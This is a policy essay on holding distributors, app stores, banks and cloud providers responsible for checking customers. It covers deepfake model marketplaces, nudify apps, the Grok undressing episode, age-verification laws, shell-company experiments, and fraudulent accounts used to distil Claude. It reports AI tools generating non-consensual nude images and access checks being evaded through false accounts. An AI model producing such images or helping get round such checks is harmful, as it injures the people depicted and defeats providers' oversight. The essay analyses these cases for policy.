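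In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), this followed new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) predicted that the change would remove all 35,000 models in its researchers' study. The ban also covered models that produce sexual images only when combined with other files, because a model of an actress no longer had to be sexual by itself to be removed. However, it also removed models used for harmless portraits and satire. It isn't clear whether the regulations or the payment processors mattered more, since both pressures came at about the same time, but a site that sells to the public can hardly ignore the companies that process its payments.

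Users archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, although the models broke that site's rules. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* also reports a search of both sites for seven terms associated with abusive images, which found more than 29,000 models. That figure is less reliable than the Oxford count, because the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many harmless models. The researchers narrowed the Civitai results to sexual image generators, but they could filter the Hugging Face results only for models that made images or video.

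*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the tools people on 4chan used to make sexual images of real people. It found 864 LoRAs of specific individuals, about 60 percent of the adapted models shared there. Nearly all the shared models, 98.7 percent, were available through a single public archive that preserves files other sites have removed. Of the models on that archive, 99.6 percent had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63 percent of these at least once, but people could still download them.

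These figures show that determined users can get models after a site removes them, but not how many casual users gave up, because people who share files on 4chan are among the most determined. Almost all the files were first posted on two commercial sites, so a check before publication might have kept many from spreading so widely.

### Should commercial distributors be liable?

The case for making distributors liable is that a site like Civitai is easier to track down than the people who upload or misuse models, and better able to pay damages. The site also decides how easy a model is to find and use, and can earn more when the model attracts visitors.

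European law made little use of this leverage when Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2023. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million, and Hugging Face probably had fewer. The draft AI Act treated such sites as neither developers nor users of AI systems.

The main reason to doubt that restrictions would help comes from Gomes, who argues that if lawmakers restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to monitor. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run models on home computers, where no host can monitor how they are used. Gomes would still include liability among several layers of control, including for platforms that host deployments without verified safeguards. He notes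 that liability creates incentives for businesses but does not reach non-commercial misuse.

The 4chan study supports part of this objection, since deleting a file from Hugging Face doesn't make it unobtainable. Liability could still reduce misuse by making files harder to find. A commercial marketplace offers search, sample images, recommendations and sometimes a button that runs the model. Someone who has to find an archive and install software is more likely to give up. The objection applies more strongly to a state-backed hacker, who needs only one copy and has the skill to use it.

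Holding model hosts liable for every harmful use would be too broad. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and a site facing unlimited claims would probably remove many useful ones. A narrower rule could require commercial sites to question uploaders, since a site can do so before a file spreads. Anyone uploading a model of an identifiable person would have to prove their identity and show that person's signed consent. The site would face a penalty if it published the model without asking for this proof or ignored clear signs that the consent was false.

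This would resemble the stockbroker's duty, because the question is narrow and concerns something that has already happened. It would also take less work than questioning downloaders, since on the Oxford figures a site would have had about 35,000 models to check, compared with almost 15 million downloads. Uploaders could disguise whom a model depicts, but then other users would have trouble finding it. Lawmakers would need an exception for satire and other lawful uses, since politicians are unlikely to consent to being mocked.

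### Applying Kraakman's conditions

| Condition | Company that runs a model | Site that distributes files |
|---|---|---|
| Direct penalties can't deter | Met for foreign or anonymous attackers | Met for many uploaders and downloaders |
| Private incentives are inadequate | Partly met: leading developers already check some users, but a small host of open models has less to lose | Mostly met: Civitai acted under outside pressure |
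| The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the wrong | Partly met: it can cut off a customer, who may find another host or download a model | Rarely met once a file has spread, but more promising before publication |
| Detection has a reasonable cost | Met for dangerous capabilities, doubtful for every user | Met for labelled models of real people, doubtful for general-purpose models |

The case for a duty is stronger for companies that run models, particularly when a customer wants a capability that few people need. Those customers are usually professionals who can provide certificates and references, and the host can keep monitoring them after granting access. Requiring an ID from everyone who wants help with an email would burden a very large number of people and reveal little about most of them.

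The reliability of identity checks depends on whether customers can get a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Its vetting may therefore only delay attackers, but defenders can use the delay. By June, Project Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. If a flaw is fixed before attackers get a similar model, they cannot exploit it in updated software. A delay helps less against image abuse, because the people in the pictures have no equivalent way to protect themselves.

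## App stores and the apps they admit

Many phone apps can make a fake nude of a classmate from an ordinary photograph, so the user doesn't have to download model files or rent a chip. Most people get their apps from stores run by Apple and Google. Both stores review an app before the public can install it, so they can question the developer when refusing the app wouldn't take it away from existing users.

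### What a store learns from a developer

A developer who joins Apple's or Google's program has to give a legal name, an address and contact details, and may have to show an ID. Organizations generally also need a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier from the credit-reporting firm Dun & Bradstreet. The store also has the developer's bank details, because it pays out their earnings.

Developers submit each app with a description, screenshots, a privacy declaration and answers to a questionnaire about violence, sex and other sensitive content. These answers largely determine the app's age rating. According to a court order reprinted in *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), Apple sets the rating from the developer's answers, Google leaves the rating to developers and the International Age Rating Coalition, and Amazon combines the developer's information with its own review.

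Automated tools and human reviewers then examine the app. Apple says it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected more than 1.9 million, so refusing a developer is routine. Once an app is on sale, the store handles most of its subscriptions and takes a cut of up to 30 percent. The store can also remove the app or close the developer's account. Removal stops new downloads, but copies already on people's phones normally keep working.

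### Where the store's view ends

Most apps that edit photographs with AI send the photograph and the user's request to a model on a remote server, which returns the edited picture. A reviewer can test what the server returns during review, but the developer can later switch models or loosen the filters without submitting a new version. Apple forbids hidden features and limits the code an app may download after review, but a change on the server may involve no new code on the phone, so the store may not notice it.

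Reviewers also work quickly. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites figures showing that Apple's reviewers spend about 13 minutes on each app. Evidence from a 2023 court case showed an average of six minutes for Samsung's store. Michael Veale, who co-wrote the study of model marketplaces, told Stokel-Walker that Samsung's reviewers "usually don't even open the app". He added that reviewers' pay depends on "getting apps in the door", which gives them the same conflict of interest as auditors.

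Stores can, however, see which search terms lead people to an app, which terms its developer pays to advertise on and what users write in their reviews. If a "face swap" app gets many of its downloads from people who searched for "undress", the store has a clear warning sign without looking at anyone's photographs.

### Apple's and Google's rules for generative AI

Google's policy for apps that generate content with AI requires developers to prevent the apps from producing prohibited material, including sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google has also advised developers to keep records of their safety tests because it may ask to see them. A separate rule bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke.

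Apple mostly applies its general rules on objectionable content, which prohibit "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Since November 2025, its guidelines have also required apps to disclose to users where they share their personal data, including with outside AI companies, and to get permission first. In its age-rating questions, Apple asks developers to consider what an AI assistant or chatbot in the app might produce.

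These rules cover the right conduct, but they rely heavily on developers' descriptions of their own apps. Neither company's published rules generally require a developer to tell the store which model an app uses or to submit test results before approval. For an app that edits pictures of people, a store could ask:

- which company runs the model, and under what account;
- what the app does when a user asks it to remove someone's clothes, with test results as proof;
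- whether the developer will report any change of model or filter;
- where else the developer advertises the app, and with what slogans.

An app store could check a developer's answers more easily than a cloud provider could check a customer's plans. A reviewer could repeat the test in a few minutes, and again a month later from a phone that the developer would not recognize as the store's.

### How nudify apps got through

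The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of an American nonprofit, ran that kind of test in January 2026. For *Broken Promises*, its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman to image and video generators and asked the apps to undress her. With face-swap apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body.

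They found 64 such apps, 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million.

The download figure greatly overstates the abuse. Many of the apps are general photo or video apps, and most people who downloaded them may never have undressed anyone. The researchers also counted apps that only put a woman in a bikini, and they judged some apps by the templates on display because those apps had no free features to test. But the study shows convincingly that the stores' checks were weak, because the researchers found the apps with obvious search terms and, where they ran tests, used only free features.

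DreamFace, with more than 10 million downloads, was presented as a tool for making videos, talking avatars and lip-sync animations. It produced a topless video of a clothed woman when the researchers asked for one in plain English. Google's store rated it suitable for users aged 13 and over, and Apple's for those aged 9 and over. A rule against apps that *claim* to undress people would not cover DreamFace, which was not presented that way, but the rules on what an app produces would.

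WonderSnap openly offered a template called "tear clothes". Its Android version produced a topless video. The iPhone version blocked the same request but did show the woman dancing in a bikini. Another app, AI Dress Up, flagged its own output as adult content and blurred it, but let the user tap to see it. Its Polish developer, Bizo Mobile, said it had strengthened the Android version's filters on the day it answered the researchers' questions. An app store might have got the same fix by asking those questions before approving the app.

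Apple told CNBC it had removed 28 of the apps, although the Tech Transparency Project counted 27, and Google soon removed 31. The group checked again in April, and Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) said the stores were still approving some nudify apps and sometimes led users to them through search and advertising. 404 Media reported that roughly 40 percent of the apps in the top ten results for terms such as "nudify" and "deepnude" could show women nude or scantily clad. Google displayed a carousel of ads for some of the most explicit ones. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* adds that 31 of the apps had ratings that made them available to minors, and that Apple removed 15 and Google seven after being contacted.

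App stores have less excuse for the ads than for the approvals. A reviewer with 13 minutes can miss what a remote server will do, but a store that sells ads on the word "nudify" knows enough to ask why a developer wants to buy them.

### The call to remove X and Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. On 9 January, three Democratic senators published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X dealt with the violations (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026).

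Senator Ron Wyden's office argued in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* that the companies should enforce their own app store rules. Apple and Google had told the public and the courts that their stores were safer than downloading apps directly, a claim the office said would be hard to believe if they ignored Grok. It also said that, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, the companies had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement.

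X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The X and Grok apps were still in Apple's and Google's stores in late January. The public record doesn't show whether Apple or Google privately pressured X, so their part in these changes, if any, is unclear.

The senators' comparison shows that the stores can act fast, but it also shows the danger of relying on that power, since the immigration apps were lawful. Removing X would also have been drastic, because the millions of people who use it to read the news would have lost updates to the whole app over one feature. A store could instead require a developer to switch off the feature by a set date, and remove the app only if the developer refuses. It has no reason to wait before removing a small app that does little except undress people in photos.

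### Europe's trader checks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces, including app stores, to identify traders before letting them offer products to European consumers. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, so a student who publishes a free app as a hobby may not count. The store must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number, email, payment account and any company registration number, and a copy of an ID or equivalent electronic identification. It must then make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, using free official databases or documents from the trader. If the trader doesn't correct a mistake, the store must suspend the trader.

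From 17 February 2025, Apple removed apps from its European stores if their developers had not declared whether they were traders, or had not supplied the details required of traders. Customers can see a trader's contact details on the app's page, which helps anyone who wants to complain or sue.

However, knowing the developer's identity would have done little about the nudify apps. Several of those in the January study already listed a developer's name and an address, in places such as California and China's Henan province. Traders must also certify that they will offer only products that comply with EU law, but the SEC told stockbrokers not to accept that kind of unsupported assurance. The European duty is a sound way to find out who is selling an app, but it doesn't require the store to find out what the app's model will do.

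### Age checks in Texas and other states

Several American states have required app stores to ask a different question: how old is the customer? In Texas, for example, the App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify each new user's age category by a "commercially reasonable method". Anyone under 18 needs an account linked to a parent's, and the store must check that the parent is an adult with legal authority over the child. The parent must approve each download and purchase separately, and approve again if the app changes significantly. Stores face penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

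Developers have to rate their apps for four age groups and explain each rating to the store. The store also sends them the user's age category and the parent's decision, and they have to act on both.

| State | When the main duties begin | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In effect since 28 May 2026 | The attorney general enforces it |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Covers existing accounts, and the attorney general can make rules on how stores check ages |
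| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Covers existing accounts, but only private lawsuits can enforce it |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Developers can generally rely on the store's information about age and consent |

Most of these dates come from Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Utah left enforcement to private lawsuits, and once the state could no longer enforce the law, the parties to a pending constitutional challenge agreed to dismiss it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). Companies may now have to wait for a family to sue before they can challenge the law in court. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to begin in 2027, is less demanding. It has the phone's operating system ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps, without requiring proof.

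Courts have disagreed about the Texas law. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked it days before it was due to take effect. The judge compared it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter, and again before the child could buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass, partly because the law exempted some apps based on their subject.

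The Fifth Circuit let the Texas law take effect while it considers the case. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the court reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Texas therefore needed to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). When the appeals court heard full argument in August, the judges discussed whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and seemed to be considering sending the case back to the district court, according to Swift's report from the hearing, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality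 of Texas app store law* (2026).

These rulings are preliminary, but the disagreement matters for any duty to question customers about AI misuse. If an app store is legally like a bookstore, a law requiring it to question people before they can get an app burdens speech and will be hard to defend. ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) took that side, objecting that Texas had "deputized" private companies as gatekeepers to the internet. A duty to question developers of photo-editing apps would affect far fewer people than a duty to question everyone with a phone, so it might survive even if the Texas law does not.

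### Should the store ask, or the app?

Supporters of the state laws argue that a family should have to prove a child's age once rather than to every app. Children can also get around dozens of separate checks more easily than one. Stores already decide which apps to admit and how those apps take payment, so an age check would be one more condition.

Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of media at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that social media platforms have been "passing the buck". She thinks they want phone makers to check ages because they fear liability and don't want sign-up to become harder. She also thinks app stores have been too lax to be an obvious choice for the job. Veale agrees that companies are shifting responsibility, but thinks making every app build its own age check would be expensive unless the tools became much cheaper.

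App stores are better placed than developers to check a user's age, because it is the same in every app. But only the developer and the company running the model can continuously observe what an app does with a photograph, so making the store solely responsible for checking this would give the job to the party that knows less.

The Texas law shows what can go wrong when a store verifies the customer's age but takes the app's rating from the developer. The Fifth Circuit read the Act as allowing stores to rely in good faith on what developers say. If DreamFace's developer gave the same kind of answer in Texas that produced the app's 9+ rating at Apple, the store would establish that a user was ten, find the right parent and then show that parent a rating that was badly wrong.

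Developers get similar protection when they rely on the store. JD Supra's *An App Developer's Guide to App Store Age-Assurance Laws* says they are generally safe if they accept the store's age information in good faith, but warns them not to ignore evidence that contradicts it. If a developer has clear and convincing information that a user is younger than the store's signal suggests, California explicitly requires the developer to use that information instead. This is a sensible way for two companies to share an inquiry, since each can rely on the other until it has a reason not to.

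### Would a duty on app stores work?

Kraakman's condition about direct penalties holds for many nudify apps but not all. American police would struggle to reach a developer in Henan, but one in San Francisco is easy to sue. Users are often harder to identify than developers, and some are schoolchildren whom few prosecutors would want to punish severely.

Apple and Google seem to have too little private incentive to check the apps they admit. They probably left these apps up because nobody at either company lost much by failing to look, rather than for the money. Even at the full 30 percent, their share of $117 million would be about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes, which is trivial for both companies. Victims may also find it hard to sue a store, partly because of Section 230. Both companies acted within days when reporters contacted them, but similar apps were back in the search results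 by April.

App stores could review risky apps more closely with few extra staff. At 13 minutes each, 7.7 million submissions take about 1.7 million hours, or the work of roughly 800 full-time reviewers. Spending an extra hour on each of 20,000 apps that edit pictures of people would take only about ten more reviewers, or about 40 if they checked each app four times a year. Doubling the review time for every app would be wasteful, since many apps, such as calculators, can't be used to make fake nude images.

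Reliability is the weakest point, because a nudify service doesn't need an app. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that undressed people in photographs, and said the sites had received 200 million visits in six months. Anyone barred from an app could open such a site in their phone's browser. Grok also works on the web, so people could have kept using it if its app had been removed. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, and iPhone users in the EU have had alternative stores since 2024. In 2025, one of those stores released a pornography app that Apple said it would never have approved. The age laws have the same gap, because a Texas teenager who can't download a social media app may be able to use its website.

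A store's refusal is therefore unlikely to stop someone determined to make a fake nude. It could still stop a 13-year-old who searches the store out of curiosity and would otherwise see an ad, a low age rating and a free trial. Nobody has measured how many of these users would go on to find a website that does the same thing, but a duty on app stores doesn't need to stop all of them to be worth an extra hour of review.

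## How inquiries fail to catch misuse

Banks and company-formation agents have had to question their customers for much longer than cloud providers or app stores, and researchers have tested how well they do it, with mostly poor results. Some firms don't ask, others collect answers without checking them, and a customer refused by one firm can often find another that accepts them.

### An experiment with invented customers

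A company-formation agent can set up a shell company online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The customer can then open a bank account or rent chips in the company's name. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, expects someone to establish who really owns each company, and in practice that falls to the agents. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether agents did this. They report in *Global Shell Games* that they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 agents in 181 countries.

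The researchers sent emails as 21 invented consultants who wanted a confidential company, and in most of them they asked what identity documents the agent needed. In the basic version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. In other versions, he worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned legal penalties. The researchers chose at random which agent got which email, so large differences in the replies probably came from the emails and not from the agents.

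Among agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the study. These are some of the results outside the United States, as percentages of the emails sent:

| Customer | Emails | No ID required | Uncertified ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
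|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Mentions legal penalties | 383 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

Agents were about as willing to sell an untraceable company to the procurement official as to the ordinary customer. They also asked the official for certified ID less often. Findley and colleagues suspect that careful agents didn't answer him, while careless ones replied as usual. Only the hint of terrorism clearly reduced the number of offers without ID.

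American agents did especially badly. Most never replied, but more than 40 percent of those who did were willing to form a company without ID. Agents in tax havens were much stricter. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) calculates that a customer would have had to approach an average of more than 25 tax-haven agents to get an untraceable company, compared with about 10 agents in rich countries. One likely reason is that rich countries had pressed tax havens to tighten their rules but had watched their own agents less closely.

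When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10 percent of approaches led to an offer without ID, up from 8.7 percent. The researchers used different lists of agents in the two rounds, so the small increase may not reflect a real change. Governments had introduced stricter ownership rules between the rounds, but the researchers found no sign that the rules had helped.

The experiment measured whether agents asked for documents, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a false one. An agent who requested a passport might have accepted a forgery, and one who didn't mention ID in an email might have asked for it later. It is also impossible to tell how many agents ignored an email because it worried them.

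Genuine documents can mislead too. In December 2009, Thai forces seized a plane in Bangkok that was carrying 35 tons of weapons from North Korea to Iran. The company that had hired the plane had one director, a 28-year-old cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A company-formation firm paid her $15 for each document she signed, and she apparently knew nothing about the weapons. Anyone who checked her passport would have found nothing wrong with it.

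### Forms that nobody checks

Firms that do question their customers may treat the answers as a formality. Findley and colleagues quote Marcus Pleyer, then FATF's president, who said in 2021 that most compliance staff and their supervisors took "a basic tick-box approach", making sure that customers had filled in the forms correctly but paying little attention to the real risks.

A second experiment supports Pleyer's complaint. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some companies looked like likely fronts for corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Under international rules, banks should examine riskier customers more closely, but the banks treated the two groups almost alike.

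The banks also responded in much the same way whether the customer offered a lot of money or a little, which is hard to explain if they were weighing profit against risk. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks may instead follow habits and standard procedures. If so, larger fines may only lead them to ask more questions, unless a regulator also tests what staff do with the answers. A cloud provider's regulator could run that test by posing as invented customers, much as the researchers did.

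A firm that wants to check an answer also needs something reliable to compare it with. For years, Britain's public register of company owners accepted entries without proof, including a "Mr XXXXXX" and a Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities. The United States has instead reduced what companies must disclose. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that a March 2025 rule exempted about 99 percent of the companies and other entities that previously had to report their owners to the Treasury. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a final rule, in force since 14 August 2026, that ended the requirement for American companies. Investigators will therefore have one less source for finding out who owns the two-month-old firm with no website.

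A country can comply on paper while its agents fail to follow the rules. In a blog post with the same title as the book *Global Shell Games*, Sharman (2014) reported almost no relationship between how well a country's agents followed the rules and the country's FATF rating. The 2022 paper instead compared agents' behaviour with an index of countries' laws and found a modest relationship, with the index accounting for about 17 percent of the variation in compliance. Stricter laws may therefore help, but a country's laws are a poor predictor of what its agents do.

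US officials have begun to criticize their own rules in similar terms. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, Treasury officials say that anti-money-laundering systems too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports. In April 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system, proposed rules meant to make banks' programs more effective (FinCEN 2026). A matching Federal Reserve proposal would have supervisors concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones. This aim is sensible, but supervisors count paperwork partly because they can't measure how many launderers a bank has deterred.

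### Crying wolf

A bank that fears punishment for missing a crime may report far too much. Takáts (2006), *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models this problem mathematically. In the model, a bank pays to check a transfer and sees a signal that the transfer is either suspicious or ordinary. It then decides whether to report the transfer to the government, which uses reports to choose what to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

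Suppose 100 of every 10,000 transfers are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. The signal will mark 90 of the laundering transfers as suspicious, along with 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, the government gets 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns a real crime. If the bank reports all 10,000 transfers, only one report in 100 concerns a real crime, the same rate the government would get by picking transfers at random.

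The bank will report a transfer when the expected fine for staying silent is greater than the cost of a report:

chance that the transfer is laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine > cost of reporting

If a report costs a bank $100 and the government would prove one in ten unreported cases of laundering, a fine above $12,000 makes it worthwhile for the bank to report a suspicious transfer. An ordinary-looking transfer has only a one in 892 chance of being laundering, so the bank will report it only if the fine exceeds $892,000. The fine also has to be large enough to make the bank check transfers, which takes about $34,000 if each check costs $20. Any fine between $34,000 and $892,000 therefore produces useful reports, while a larger one makes the bank report ordinary-looking transfers too.

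Takáts shows that a fine large enough to make the bank report everything is worse than no fine, because the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would without any reports, and the bank still pays for the checks and paperwork. He proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost when extra reports make the useful ones harder to find. He also concludes that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, which already makes the bank more likely to be fined.

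The model depends on the assumption that a report conveys only that the bank is suspicious, not how suspicious it is or why. Real reports contain more than that, and investigators can search them by name, so a report that nobody reads this year may still help when its subject becomes a suspect three years later. Excess reports therefore do less damage in a searchable archive than in a queue that somebody has to work through.

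The evidence is mixed. In the years before Takáts wrote, American fines rose, banks filed more reports and prosecutions for money laundering fell. His model predicts this pattern, although prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to poor reports. The two findings are compatible, because moderate pressure improves reporting in Takáts's model too.

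American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. Businesses also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which the law requires whether or not anything looks suspicious. Government users searched the combined records almost 64 million times.

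Officials search the reports heavily, but GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports in FinCEN's main database from 2014 through 2023. That figure doesn't cover suspicious activity reports, but sources told BuzzFeed News that most of those also go unread. Banks don't have to stop the transactions they report, so they can still process the payments and keep their fees.

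An AI reporting duty could avoid a flood of reports if it covered few enough customers. Only a small number of companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so officials could read every report about them. But if lawmakers set fines only for failing to report suspicious users, a model host with millions of users would have good reason to report anyone who asked about viruses.

### Gaps between gatekeepers

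When several companies handle the same customer, each may assume that another has done the checking. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Andrew Tuch, describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a business deal as an "interlocking web" of protection. Each has different expertise and sees different information, so their checks overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

An app used for fraud could go undetected in a similar way. The cloud provider might notice that an unrelated company pays the bill. The model host might see many requests for polite messages about overdue accounts, and the app store might see a new developer with no other apps. Each fact has an innocent explanation, so none of the three companies would have much reason to ask questions, though somebody who knew all three facts probably would.

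Adding another gatekeeper also helps less if both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a cloud provider and an app store each catch half of all fraudsters. If their checks are independent, the app store catches half of those who got past the cloud provider, and together they stop 75 percent. If both buy identity checks from the same outside firm, a false passport that fools one will fool the other, and together they still stop only 50 percent.

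Gatekeepers also have less reason to check carefully when they expect others to do it. Suppose an app store loses $1,000 whenever a fraudster gets through, and checks costing $300 per fraudulent applicant would catch half of them. If no one else is checking, the store saves $500 per fraudulent applicant, so the checks are worthwhile. If the cloud provider has already stopped half of the fraudsters, the same spending saves only $250, and the store does better to skip the checks. The cloud provider can reason the same way about the store, and, as in the iStorage case, nobody may investigate.

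Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting gatekeepers share information with each other. US law allows financial institutions that register with FinCEN to do this when they suspect money laundering. More than 7,200 have registered, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 mentioned this kind of sharing, a little over 1 percent. In a separate program, investigators send FinCEN the names of suspects, and FinCEN asks banks whether they have dealt with them. In the same year, 1,065 of these requests produced 64,259 matches.

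Cloud providers may hesitate to discuss customers with competitors because antitrust law restricts some kinds of cooperation. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on what providers may share. Reporting to a regulator could also bring scattered facts together. Tuch supports the proposal by Gadinis and Mangels to make gatekeepers report their suspicions, and in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* he suggests extending it to cover deals that involve several gatekeepers. Reporting would help only if the regulator could pick out the useful reports, which is the difficulty Takáts identified.

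### Customers who go elsewhere

Even a gatekeeper that detects a misuser may only drive the misuser to another supplier. A University of Colorado Boulder article (2026) describes research by economist Alessandro Peri and a co-author on how anti-money-laundering rules in one part of the world can cause laundering to take hold elsewhere, and in different forms.

A duty of inquiry can fail to stop most misusers even when each step seems fairly successful on its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that the duty covers 80 percent of providers and that 100 misusers are spread evenly among all providers. The covered providers serve 80 of the misusers and detect half, or 40. If 60 percent of those 40, or 24, find another supplier, the duty stops 16 misusers and the other 84 still get what they want.

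| Change to the example | Covered | Detected | Find another supplier | Stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 60% | 16 |
| Cover every provider | 100% | 50% | 60% | 20 |
| Detect more misusers | 80% | 75% | 60% | 24 |
| Make switching harder | 80% | 50% | 30% | 28 |

In this example, halving the share who find another supplier does more good than covering every provider. In practice, covering more providers would also make switching harder, because a refused customer would have fewer places to go. Misusers also wouldn't be spread evenly across providers, because those who knew about the duty would go to an uncovered one first, so the real result could be worse than 16.

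The number of tries also matters. In the first shell-company experiment, fewer than one in ten approaches led to an offer without ID, but a customer could still expect to get one after about 11 emails. If a refused misuser loses only the time it takes to write to the next supplier, the least careful suppliers matter more than the average one.

How easily a misuser can switch depends on what they need. Someone making fake nude images can use a home computer. A barred company that wants to train a leading model has fewer alternatives, though it could still buy smuggled chips, use Chinese ones or rent from a provider that ignores American rules.

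The government also loses information when customers turn to substitutes. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, partly because it would encourage China to build its own capacity or find access elsewhere. Once a customer has left, an American provider can no longer see how much computing that customer uses or cut off its access. This is a good argument for limiting some customers instead of refusing them, at least where the government wants to keep watching them.

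### Fraudulent accounts and diverted chips

AI companies have already had customers who lie about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. It said the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through those accounts and used the answers to train their own models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so honest answers at sign-up should have kept the companies out.

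The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many false accounts had got past its own checks. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic eventually found them by watching how customers used the model, which supports monitoring after sign-up. By then the copying had happened, and closing the accounts could not recover the answers the model had already given.

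False answers have also helped people export chips illegally. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to export crimes. According to the US Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and false paperwork hid what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million in payments came from China. The sellers had a false story about the destination, while the banks could see where the payments came from, so the relevant information was divided between gatekeepers.

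Other cases remain unproved. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, of export violations. It also notes that the November rule singles out five countries for their risk of diversion without giving the evidence against each one. Court cases can't show how common diversion is, because they include only the people investigators caught.

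### What partial screening can still do

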